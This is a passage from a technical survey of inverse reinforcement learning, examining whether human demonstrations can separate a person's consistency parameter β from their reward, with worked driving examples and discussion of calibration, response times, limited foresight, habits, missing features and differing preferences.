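where N(a) is the number of times the learner has taken action a. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks towards zero if the learner's estimates improve quickly enough and every action remains reasonably common. Their guarantee also covers several states, though it gives less weight to states that the learner rarely visits. The observer has to know β.

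The guarantee is weak for consistent people because it gets worse as the rarest action becomes rarer. For a driver with β = 4 who already knows that the gap is 1, it limits the error in each road's estimated value only to about 4 after 1,000 choices, with 95% confidence, which is too loose to be useful. The actual standard error is about 0.03, so the method can work much better than the guarantee implies.

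Early choices are a bigger practical problem. Suppose a driver with β = 4 chooses at random for the first 100 trips and then knows the true gap. After another 100 trips, the driver has taken the better road 74% of the time, and the formula gives a gap of 0.26 instead of 1. If the driver makes 1,000 more trips instead of 100, the estimate is still only 0.68. An analyst who left out the first 100 trips would get about 1 in both cases.

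Leaving out early trips requires knowing when the driver stopped learning. An analyst can instead let each person's apparent β depend on how many times they have visited a state, so that early mistakes count for less without a chosen cut-off. This adds parameters for each person, which makes a shared prior more useful. If most drivers learn a junction in about 20 visits, an analyst can assume something similar for a driver who has been there only five times.

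## What demonstrations cannot reveal about consistency and reward

A fitting method can produce a β for every driver and every junction even when the demonstrations don't determine one. If the analyst had unlimited data and knew each driver's choice probabilities exactly, any remaining uncertainty would come from different combinations of reward and temperature that predict the same choices.

### When β is known

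Even when β is known, a softmax policy determines the reward only up to two kinds of change. Skalse and colleagues prove this both for the softmax over optimal values and for the soft Bellman model.

One kind is potential shaping, in which the analyst picks any number Φ(s) for each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose there is no discounting and Φ is 5 at one junction and 0 everywhere else. The driver gains 5 on arriving at that junction and loses 5 on leaving it by any exit, so no choice changes.

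The other kind is redistribution over next states. If a turn leads to one of two places by chance, only its average reward affects behaviour, so the analyst can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for the other, as long as the average stays the same. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, this freedom disappears and only one free number per state remains.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains the same gap by counting. A state with n actions has n rewards, but its choice probabilities provide only n − 1 independent numbers. An analyst can close the gap by assuming the reward of one anchor action in every state. If that assumption is wrong, the model still fits the choices perfectly but may mispredict behaviour when circumstances change.

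Neither change affects which policy is best on the roads where the drivers were recorded. On other roads the reward may be useless, because Skalse and colleagues show that redistribution can give any average reward to a move whose outcome probabilities have changed. Their results assume that later rewards lose value at a constant rate per step. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that under other forms of discounting, demonstrations generally don't contain enough information about the reward to identify the optimal policy.

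### One driver and an unknown temperature

Now suppose that the temperature is unknown and can vary by state. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any positive function μ(s). The reward

r(s, a) = μ(s) log π(a | s)

reproduces π exactly. To check this in the soft Bellman equation, guess that V is zero in every state. Then Q(s, a) equals r(s, a), and

V(s) = μ(s) log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/μ(s)) = μ(s) log Σ_a π(a | s) = μ(s) log 1 = 0

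The guess is therefore correct, and the softmax rule gives exp(Q(s, a)/μ(s)) = π(a | s). Rawat and Rust describe this reward for a temperature of 1 and call it the trivial estimator. The same steps work for every other μ(s). Potential shaping then adds its own free number per state, so the full set of rewards that fit is

r(s, a) = μ(s) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

for any μ(s) and any V(s).

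At the busy junction in the earlier example, drivers take the good exit 66% of the time. With μ = 1, the formula gives the exits rewards of −0.41 and −1.08, a gap of 0.67. With μ = 3, it gives −1.24 and −3.24, a gap of 2, but the predicted share of drivers taking the good exit is still 66%.

The trivial reward fits the demonstrations by penalising whatever the driver rarely does, so it predicts poorly in new situations. Suppose a driver with μ = 1 turns left 88% of the time because the left road leads home, which is worth 2, and the right road leads somewhere worth 0. The trivial reward is −0.13 for turning left, −2.13 for turning right, and 0 for getting home. If roadworks swap the two destinations, a driver with the true reward turns left only 12% of the time, but the trivial reward still predicts left turns 88% of the time.

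Demonstrations also don't constrain a β(s) that applies only when the agent chooses an action. For any positive β(s), the reward (1/β(s)) log(π(a | s)/π_max(s)), where π_max(s) is the probability of the most likely action in s, makes every state's optimal value zero and reproduces the demonstrated policy π.

One driver's demonstrations contain no information about μ(s) unless the analyst restricts the reward. Researchers could estimate μ(s) for Borlänge because the reward there depended on only a few road features.

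### Several drivers with the same reward

Adding people who want the same thing helps, but only with comparisons between them. In a one-step choice between two exits, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of taking the better exit) for person i in state s are

βᵢ(s) × gap(s)

Suppose A and B each choose at a fork and at an interchange. In each state s, the gap in value between the options is the same for everyone, so dividing A's log-odds by B's gives β_A(s)/β_B(s).

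| | Fork | Interchange |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the better exit | 98.2% | 88.1% |
| B takes the better exit | 62.2% | 56.2% |
| A's log-odds | 4 | 2 |
| B's log-odds | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A is 8 times as consistent as B at both places. But the reward gap could be 1 at both, with everyone's β halved at the interchange, or the βs could stay at 4 and 0.5, with a gap of only 0.5 at the interchange. Recording a hundred more drivers would not show which is right, because either explanation would halve their log-odds at the interchange too. The data can show that one driver handles interchanges unusually well relative to the others, but not that interchanges are hard for everyone.

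When a junction has three or more exits, the choices also reveal the relative sizes of the gaps within that junction. These relative sizes should be the same for every driver if the drivers share a reward, so the analyst can test that assumption. The overall scale of the gaps at each junction remains unknown.

If β varies only between people, the problem disappears, because the model rules out some junctions being harder for everyone. The gaps at different junctions are then comparable, and only one overall scale is unknown. But the lottery and game studies are evidence against this assumption about people.

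Observing several people with a shared reward is not enough on its own to separate the multiplier β(s) from the reward, although Lerner relies on it to do so. In Lerner's model, a path's probability depends on the products βᵢ(s) r(s), so halving everyone's multiplier in a state and doubling the reward there leaves every path's probability unchanged.

The missing information comes from the features, because Lerner's reward and multipliers are weighted sums of the same features. Suppose the features are a road's length ℓ and its traffic c, and one driver's choices show that each road adds −ℓ(ℓ + c) to the log-probability of a path. The reward could be −ℓ with a multiplier of ℓ + c, or −(ℓ + c) with a multiplier of ℓ. If a second driver has the same reward but each road adds −ℓ(ℓ + 3c), the reward must be −ℓ, up to scale, because ℓ is the only factor common to both expressions.

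This works if the roads vary enough in both features and the drivers differ in more than their overall level. If the other driver's multiplier were 2(ℓ + c), both readings would still fit the demonstrations. If every road had its own feature, many more readings would fit too, because a weighted sum could then be any function of the road. Lerner's method therefore relies on consistency being a linear function of a few known features.

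### How far sequences help

On a longer trip, how randomly a driver chooses at a later junction can affect whether the driver goes there at all. This effect provides evidence that is missing from one-step choices.

Suppose driver A takes the good exit from a junction 88% of the time and driver B takes it 62% of the time, and the bad exit is worth 0. These rates are consistent with the good exit being worth 1, with temperatures of 0.5 for A and 2 for B, or worth 2, with temperatures of 1 and 4. One step earlier, both drivers choose between heading for this junction and taking a road with no further choices, and both have a temperature of 1 there. The rewards of the two roads are unknown but the same for A and B, so they cancel when we compare the drivers. The table shows how much B's log-odds of heading for the junction exceed A's.

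| Model | Good exit worth 1 | Good exit worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Bellman equation with an entropy bonus | +0.88 | +1.77 |
| The same, with a KL cost | −0.16 | −0.31 |
| β(s) at the moment of choice only | 0 | 0 |

In both soft Bellman versions, the earlier choice distinguishes the two explanations. Driver B is more attracted to the junction under the entropy bonus, because B gets a larger bonus for choosing more randomly there, while driver A is more attracted under the KL cost, because A will choose better. If drivers ignore their future mistakes, the earlier choice does not distinguish the explanations. Links between states therefore help only an analyst who already knows how people allow for their own later errors.

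The example also assumed that the temperature at the earlier choice was known. If every driver's temperature is unknown at every junction, and every junction has two exits, each additional driver adds one log-odds and one unknown temperature per junction, so adding drivers never resolves the ambiguity. With three or more exits, each driver adds at least two log-odds per unknown temperature, and in the soft Bellman versions enough drivers can in principle determine the temperatures up to one overall scale.

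### Low expertise or a less decisive policy

ILEED, which gives each person an expertise level in each state, has a similar ambiguity. Beliaev and colleagues point out that the true policy can look like a low-expertise version of another policy. ILEED might then learn that other policy and compensate by underestimating everyone's expertise.

They give a small example with three actions and three states. The first state requires one skill, the third requires another, and the second requires both. In the first state, the true policy takes action 1 with probability 80% and each of the others with probability 10%. One person follows it exactly, and another takes action 1 only 40% of the time. But behavior in the first state alone can't rule out that the best policy always takes action 1 and the two people have expertise levels of 0.7 and 0.1. These would produce the same 80% and 40%, since the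 rest of each person's choices are uniformly random.

The second state can rule out the alternative because its skill vector is the sum of the other two states' vectors. The log-odds of a person's expertise there, log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), must therefore equal the sum of the log-odds in the other two states. The first person's expertise is 0.7 in the first state and about 0.14 in the third, which implies 0.28 in the second. With that expertise, random choice alone would lead the person to take each action at least 24% of the time, but this person never takes action 1 in the second state.

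Beliaev and colleagues' Lemma 3.4 generalises this. If every state's skill vector is a weighted sum of other states' vectors, and no set of constants can rescale everyone's expertise consistently with those sums, then only the true policy has the highest likelihood. More demonstrators make such constants less likely to exist. If the vectors are linearly independent, the method can adjust expertise in one state without affecting any other, so the false policy also has the highest likelihood.

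The proof assumes that the analyst already knows which skills each state requires. In practice, ILEED learns this from the same demonstrations, so the guarantee doesn't cover the method as people use it. The guarantee also applies only to the policy, not the reward. An analyst who recovered the true policy exactly would still face all the ambiguity described above when trying to explain it.

### Scale and taste

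Economists who model choices call β the scale and the reward weights the tastes. In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere pointed out that because the two are confounded, groups of people with identical tastes can have different estimated weights.

Suppose the estimated weights for time and comfort are 2 and 3 in one group and 1 and 1.5 in another. The two groups could have the same tastes, with β half as large in the second. If the second group's weights are 1 and 3 instead, a change in β alone can't explain the difference, so tastes must differ. But the second group's β relative to the first's is still unknown. The second group may have the same β and care half as much about time, or it may have half the β and care twice as much about comfort.

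Many later models let both scale and tastes vary from person to person. Stephane Hess and John Rose argued in 2012 that such models cannot separate the two, and that the models fit better because they allow more flexible patterns of weights. An analyst can separate scale from tastes by assuming that one weight, such as the weight on a dollar, is the same for everybody. But if richer people care less about a dollar, the analyst will infer that they are less consistent.

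### Any reward fits some planner

All of these results assume that people choose by softmax or by a mixture with random action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner. A planner is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. They prove that for every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof is one line long, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy.

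A learner that can't rule out any reward has no safe course of action, because whatever it does, it loses at least half as much as it could in the worst case under some possible reward.

One might hope to reject absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations are barely longer than a description of the behaviour itself:

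- The person wants nothing and acts by fixed rules.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each thing they actually do, and always takes the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for each thing they do, and always takes the lowest.

A sensible explanation has to be longer because it must also specify which of the person's actions were mistakes. The trivial reward μ(s) log π(a | s) is a softmax counterpart of the second item on the list.

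Reversing both the planner and the reward also leaves behaviour unchanged and makes their description only slightly longer. In a softmax model, −β with the reward −r predicts the same choices as β with r. A highly rated chess player could therefore want to lose but consistently choose moves that tend to win. Most methods exclude this possibility by requiring β to be positive, a reasonable assumption that doesn't come from the data.

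The argument about simplicity depends on the programming language, because a contrived language could make any chosen explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and claim the result only for reasonable languages, which nobody has defined precisely. The one-line theorem doesn't depend on the language. Reward inference is still possible under the theorem, because assuming a softmax with a positive β excludes nearly all of the planners it allows, but the analyst has to justify that assumption by something other than the demonstrations. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions, and note that people must share some of them, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

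### Calibration tasks

The most direct way to separate β from the reward is to estimate β on calibration tasks where the reward is known, then use that estimate to interpret choices where the reward is unknown.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) states that β is not identifiable without a calibration reward. This is true of β's absolute value when the reward can have any size. But if two people share a reward, the ratio of their βs in the same state can be identified without calibration. In one-step choices, it is therefore enough to calibrate one driver at every junction, since the ratios give everyone else's β. Calibrating every driver at one junction is enough only if each driver's β is the same at all junctions.

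Fitting β to people who are given a reward requires them to adopt that reward. Ghosal and colleagues, who fitted β this way, describe it as having to "incept" a reward into a person's head. They note that such calibration has worked in a driving simulator but may be difficult elsewhere. In some activities, the reward is already known. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that treats winning the game as worth 1 and losing it as worth 0. Fixing the reward let the researchers infer what the players believed about their serves, but they could not have inferred both the beliefs and the reward.

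The β from calibration must also apply to the task of interest, and it might not if a bonus makes drivers concentrate harder than usual. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to simulated people under many different rewards. The fitted β hardly depended on the reward for short-sighted people, but it varied much more for people who misjudged the chances of good and bad outcomes. For that second group, a β fitted under one reward could be wrong for another.

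Even a β that transfers well may not be enough to infer the reward accurately. When the simulated people were extremely short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.1, the fitted β was stable and a softmax could describe their behaviour closely. The learner still did worse than one with an exact model of the bias, because all the candidate rewards explained the behaviour about equally well.

### Restricted features

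An analyst can do without calibration if the same feature affects both easy and hard decisions. Suppose drivers avoid a toll 88% of the time at forks and 62% at interchanges. The log-odds are 2 and 0.5, so if the toll matters equally in both places, β is four times as high at the forks. The analyst can use this ratio to correct the estimated values of the other features at forks and interchanges. This comparison was impossible in the original example because the toll appeared only at forks and the jam only at interchanges.

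The assumption is that the reward depends only on the listed features, with the same weights everywhere. If avoiding the toll at an interchange also means crossing three lanes of traffic, and no listed feature covers that, drivers' dislike of changing lanes will produce a falsely low estimate of β.

### The same person in several environments

Changing the environment can also separate consistency from reward. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that, if the temperature is known, two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities are enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

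If β(s) is unknown, an analyst could look for the same choice in different places. Suppose drivers choosing between two roads at an interchange take the better one 68% of the time. Roadworks then move the choice to a well-signed fork, where drivers take the better one 95% of the time. The roads beyond are the same, so the rise in log-odds from about 0.75 to about 3 means that β is about four times as high at the fork.

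This assumes that the turns themselves have the same reward at both places and that the drivers' tastes stay the same when the roads change. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that observing people in more environments may not help if the planner is unrestricted, since it could behave differently in each one.

### Response times

Decision times seem promising because people tend to take longer over close decisions. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold in favour of one option. The drift is the average speed at which evidence builds up for the better option. Accuracy depends on the drift multiplied by the threshold, and for a given accuracy the average decision time depends on the threshold divided by the drift. An observer who measures both accuracy and average decision time can therefore work out the drift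 and the threshold.

Suppose drivers choose correctly 73% of the time at each of two junctions but take four times as long to decide at one of them. The model implies half the drift and twice the threshold at the slower junction. If drift is proportional to the value gap, with the same constant at both junctions, then the value gap is half as large at the slower junction and β is twice as high.

However, the constant may differ between junctions. A confusing interchange could slow the build-up of evidence and halve the drift even if the value gap were the same. Response times separate caution from drift, but drift is the product of the value gap and the ease of the comparison. To infer reward from drift, the analyst has to assume that comparisons are equally easy at every junction or measure their ease by calibration.

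## Inconsistency, systematic error, short foresight or a different goal

Calibration tasks and response times can help an analyst estimate β, but only if people's mistakes are the kind that β describes. In a softmax model, every departure from the best option is a random slip. But a driver who keeps taking the slower road may have a fixed habit, look only a short way ahead, care about something the reward model leaves out, or want something different from other drivers. With enough temperatures in the model, an analyst can fit any of these behaviors by lowering β, and the learned reward can then be wrong.

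### Mistakes that repeat

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who can walk to work by three routes, worth 5, 4 and 1. The person takes the route worth 4 on four days in a row. At β = 1, a softmax gives that route a probability of 27%, so four such days have a probability of about 0.5%. If the analyst knows the reward and β, past choices don't affect the model's prediction, so it still gives the best route a probability of 72% on the fifth day. Changing β hardly helps, since no positive β gives the second-best route a probability above about 36%.

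Laidlaw and Dragan apply the softmax to whole policies instead of single trips:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. The person draws one policy and keeps it, so a mistake on Monday makes the same mistake on Tuesday more likely. After the four days, this model gives the second-best route a probability of 73%.

Repeated visits to the same place can distinguish habits from random slips. Suppose ten drivers each pass a junction with two exits ten times, and take the worse exit on 30 of the 100 trips. If they all have the same β, the number of mistakes per driver has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If three drivers always take the worse exit and the other seven never do, the standard deviation is 4.6. Differences in β between drivers would also widen the spread, but even a driver with β = 0 takes the worse exit only half the time on average, and has a 0.1% chance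 of taking it on all ten trips.

A habit also misleads an analyst who is trying to learn the reward, because under a softmax model every repetition counts as new evidence. Suppose a driver has two routes, and the analyst compares a reward that makes one better by 1 with a reward that makes the other better by 1. At β = 1, four trips on the same route give odds of 55 to 1 for the reward that favours it. If the driver chose once by softmax and then stuck to that route, the four trips contain only one real choice, and the odds are 2.7 to 1.

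Laidlaw and Dragan tested their policy model on recordings of people playing *Overcooked* in pairs, using the aim of the game as the reward. In all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary softmax predicted players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy model learned about each player only from the current game, which lasted about three minutes, but it predicted actions almost as well as a model trained on recordings of other players.

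However, the researchers set the temperature to 0.1 in both models instead of fitting it to people. A softmax with a very high temperature is the same as random guessing, so a fitted temperature should do at least about as well as guessing, and one that varied by state might do better. Players stood still in most of the recorded actions, so a model can score well partly by learning that people often wait. The experiment is good evidence that earlier actions help predict later ones, which a softmax can't capture at any temperature, but it doesn't show how much of the softmax's failure came from a badly chosen temperature.

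The researchers expect their model to improve reward learning too, but they did not test this. The reward bias that Beliaev and Pedarsani give each person is another way to represent repeated mistakes. But people in the lottery experiments often changed their answer to the same problem, so not all mistakes repeat. An analyst may therefore need to model both a habit and a temperature for each person.

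### Short foresight

Suppose a driver chooses between two roads, the first with a reward of 1 at the next junction and nothing after that, and the second with nothing at the next junction and a reward of 3 at the one after. A driver with β = 2 who looks only one junction ahead compares 1 with 0 and takes the first road 88% of the time. A softmax over the full values can't explain this, because it favors the second road at any positive β. If the analyst uses that model to learn the reward, the estimate of the later reward will be too low.

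To test for short foresight, an experimenter could move a reward closer without changing its size. If the reward of 3 were at the next junction, the same driver would take the second road 98% of the time. A softmax over undiscounted total rewards predicts no change in the driver's choices, because both totals stay the same.

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) replace the temperature with an amount of computation. They assume people plan with an algorithm that can stop at any time and still give an answer, such as a search that looks one move further ahead at each step. The analyst runs the algorithm once, notes what it would choose at each stopping point, and estimates how likely each person is to stop at each one. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) similarly models people as searching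 up to a random limit, carrying out part of a plan, and then planning again.

Jacob and colleagues first simulated five agents that looked between 1 and 20 moves ahead in a maze. Their budget model predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a model with a fitted temperature. The fitted temperatures also did not differ significantly between the five agents. This is a weak test, because the agents followed the budget model exactly. The temperature model also did worse than random guessing among the four directions, which would be right 25% of the time, so it was not a strong baseline.

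A game with human players gives a fairer comparison. One player described one of three colours, and the other had to pick it out. The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player would understand a word. The researchers grouped the games by either the players' skill or how similar the colours were, and fitted budgets and temperatures to each group. The table shows how often each model identified the colour the speaker meant.

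| | Sorted by skill | Sorted by difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted temperature | 83.9% | 83.5% |
| Fitted budget | 84.0% | 82.7% |

A temperature for each level of difficulty is a simple state-dependent temperature, and here it predicted slightly better than the budget. A model with no such reasoning reached 83.3%, so neither approach had much room to improve on it. The budgets were easier to interpret, because the weakest players appeared to do no extra reasoning and the stronger players appeared to do some, while the temperatures showed no clear pattern.

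In chess, Jacob and colleagues predicted about 44.2% of moves by fitting a planning budget, and between 43.6% and 43.8% by instead fitting how much the search relies on an initial guess. The fitted budgets rose with the player's rating and with the time allowed for the game, as they should if they measure planning. But the experiment did not include a fitted temperature, so it doesn't show whether planning limits explain players' mistakes better than a varying β does.

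### Planning depth that varies by state

People may look further ahead in some situations than in others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with AIRL, the adversarial method described earlier. The resulting method, SC-AIRL, learns one reward for each person and four policies that plan to different depths. A separate network then learns how much weight to give each policy in each state.

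They used recordings of 52 people crossing simulated roads on foot and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The depths ranged from 2 to 10 steps for the pedestrians and from 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds, for the drivers. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the person's in episodes held out from training.

| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
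| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Four depths, with weights fixed during each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Four depths, with weights that vary by state (SC-AIRL) | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, without a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

SC-AIRL improves on standard AIRL by 9.8 points for the pedestrians and 8.9 for the drivers. Varying the depth by state accounts for only 3.0 and 4.3 of those points, since the model with fixed weights achieves the rest. The drivers did nothing on 79.4% of the held-out steps, so a model that always predicted "do nothing" would beat SC-AIRL on this measure, though it would be useless for learning a reward.

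None of the models that Kim and colleagues compared has a state-dependent temperature. This matters because standard AIRL was very overconfident. Its average negative log probability for the pedestrians' actions was 15.67, compared with 1.58 for SC-AIRL. Giving all five actions equal probability would score 1.61, and raising the standard policy's temperature far enough would bring it to about the same score. Nearly all of SC-AIRL's improvement on this measure could therefore come from less confident predictions, with no change in foresight.

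The gains in the table are harder to attribute to temperature. Raising the temperature only at the moment of choice spreads probability more evenly across actions but doesn't change which action is most probable. A temperature learned together with the reward, as in the method of Bui and colleagues, could change which action is most probable. A direct comparison with that method would show whether varying foresight predicts people better than varying μ(s).

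The fitted depth also may not measure how far people look ahead. Each policy adds up the learned reward for a set number of steps, then uses an estimated value for everything after that. Kim and colleagues note that if this estimate were exact, the expected training signal would be the same at every depth. The policies therefore differ because the estimates are imperfect, and people's planning may be imperfect in other ways. On the highway, the measured change in a driver's depth near another car was only weakly reproducible across training runs. The researchers suggest putting the same people under time pressure, which should reduce the fitted depth if it reflects foresight.

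Modelling foresight changed the learned reward only slightly more than training the same method again did. The rewards from SC-AIRL and standard AIRL had an average correlation of 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers. Two runs of the same method had correlations of about 0.80 to 0.85 for the pedestrians and 0.83 to 0.88 for the drivers. These results support state-dependent foresight as a way to predict behaviour, but they aren't evidence that it gives a more accurate account of what people want.

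### Features missing from the reward

Behaviour can look random because the analyst has left out something people care about. Suppose drivers with β = 2 choose between a faster and a slower road. Saving time is worth 1 to them and scenery is worth 2, but the reward model includes only time. The scenic road is the faster one on half the trips.

| | Scenic road is faster | Scenic road is slower |
|---|---|---|
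| Drivers take the slower road | 0.2% | 88% |
| A model with only time and a low β predicts | 44% | 44% |

Drivers take the slower road on 44% of trips overall. If the analyst knows that saving time is worth 1, the fitted β is 0.23, about a ninth of the true value. If the analyst instead knows that β is 2, saving time appears to be worth only 0.12. Both errors come from leaving scenery out of the reward, and adding it would correct them.

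In 2020, Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed using a low β as a warning that a robot's reward model may lack something. The robot estimates β together with the reward each time a person guides or corrects it, and the estimate is low if none of the rewards the robot can represent explains what the person did. The researchers call this estimate situational confidence because it measures how well the robot's model explains the person in a particular situation. When confidence is low, the robot changes its reward only a little, which is safer than learning the wrong reward from a correction it can't represent.

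On this view, a high μ(s) at a junction may be due more to the model than to the drivers. The analyst can look for a missing feature by comparing trips with apparent mistakes to trips without them. In the table, almost all the apparent mistakes occur when the scenic road is slower. Random slips would be equally common in both columns, since the time saving is the same.

Situational confidence doesn't detect every missing feature. If the scenic road were slower on 80% of trips, drivers would take the faster road only 29% of the time. The fit would then imply that drivers dislike saving time, and β would not be unusually low. Even when β is low, it prevents some bad updates but doesn't identify the missing feature, so the robot still has to ask the person or try new features to learn what the correction was about.

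### Eight people who choose X and two who choose Y

A person-specific β can also hide a difference in what people want. Suppose ten people each choose ten times between X and Y. Eight always choose X and two always choose Y. An analyst fits a separate β for each person, assuming that everyone shares one reward and that β can't be negative.

The data are most probable if X is better. The eight people who chose X then get a very high β. For the other two, any positive β would make Y less likely than X, so the best fit is β = 0. In Beliaev and Pedarsani's gradient, each person's effect on the shared reward is multiplied by their β, so these two people have no influence on it. The model treats their choices as random, even though each chose Y ten times out of ten, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,000 under random choice.

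With a single temperature, the two people still supply a fifth of the data. The pooled fit reproduces the overall 80% rate for X, which at β = 1 gives a value gap of 1.39. Without the two people, the estimated gap would grow without limit. Including them can therefore change a planner's choice when something else favours Y. For example, if X carried a penalty of 2 relative to Y, in the same units, a planner using the pooled reward would choose Y, while one using the person-specific fit would choose X however large the penalty.

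A shared prior on β makes the difference less extreme. With the prior described earlier and the value gap held at 1, someone who chose Y ten times would get a β of 0.48 instead of 0, while someone who chose X ten times would get 3.4. The two people who chose Y would keep some influence, but much less than the others.

Whether the two people who chose Y should influence the estimated reward depends on why they chose it. If all ten people wanted the quickest route to a hospital and X was quicker, the two were wrong, and counting their choices would make the estimate worse. Setting β = 0 for them correctly leaves their choices out, although it still predicts their behaviour badly. But if X is a quiet road and Y is a coast road, the two may prefer the coast. Ignoring their choices then gives a reward that fits only eight people but is taken to describe all ten.

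The strongest reason to distrust the zero is that it depends on how many other people made the same choice. If eight people had chosen Y and two had chosen X, the two who originally chose Y could have received a very high β for the same behavior. In this example, their β therefore measures conformity rather than consistency. Asking each person the same question repeatedly would show that all ten are equally consistent.

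Allowing a negative β, as Shejole and colleagues do for online workers, makes the problem worse if people differ in taste. The fitted β for the two people would be strongly negative, so every choice of Y would count as evidence for X. That is useful when a worker misread the instructions and picks the worse item by mistake, but not when the worker likes Y.

The pooled fit doesn't require deciding who is mistaken, but it doesn't represent the two people well either. Its learned reward still ranks X first, so a system that always takes the highest-reward option will never choose Y when the two cost the same. The gap of 1.39 depends only on the share of choices that went to X, so it would be the same even if the two people cared far more about the outcome than the other eight.

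### Separate rewards and their cost

The analyst can avoid this problem by giving each person their own reward. The two people who chose Y then prefer Y, and their β can be as high as anyone else's. Beliaev and Pedarsani's reward biases allow this in a model that also has a shared reward. But once a bias fully explains someone's choices, that person's mismatch is zero, and they again have no influence on the shared reward. Their preference for Y is then recorded only in the bias, which the method treats as an error and leaves out when it trains the final policy.

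A penalty on large biases gives the two people some influence back. Suppose everyone has β = 1, and individual choices imply a gap of 2 in favour of X for eight people and 2 in favour of Y for the other two. If the analyst adds a small penalty on the squared biases, the shared gap becomes the average of the ten gaps, which is 1.2 in favour of X. This average is a compromise between the ten people's rewards rather than an estimate of any one person's reward.

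Fitting a separate reward for each person takes much more data from each of them. Kim and colleagues did this for pedestrians, using between 85 and 146 recorded episodes and up to 75 hours of computation per person. An analyst with only a few recordings of each person could instead sort people into a small number of groups and fit one reward to each group. In the example, two groups would be enough to represent all ten people, though a real population may not divide so neatly.

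The larger problem is that β no longer gives a meaningful comparison between people. Scale and taste are then confounded, as described earlier, so the analyst needs an extra assumption to say who chooses more consistently. The analyst needs a similar assumption to say whose preference is stronger when one decision affects everybody.

Separate rewards can also misrepresent mistakes as preferences. If the two people chose Y because they wrongly believed that X was closed, a separate reward would treat Y as their preference, and a system that relied on it would keep wrongly sending them to Y. As the impossibility results imply, the choices alone can't show whether they prefer Y or hold a false belief, but an experimenter could tell them that X is open and see what they choose. If they switch to X, their earlier choices came from a false belief. If they still choose Y, and do as well as everyone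 else on tasks with a known reward, then a low β is a poor explanation and a real difference in preference is more plausible.
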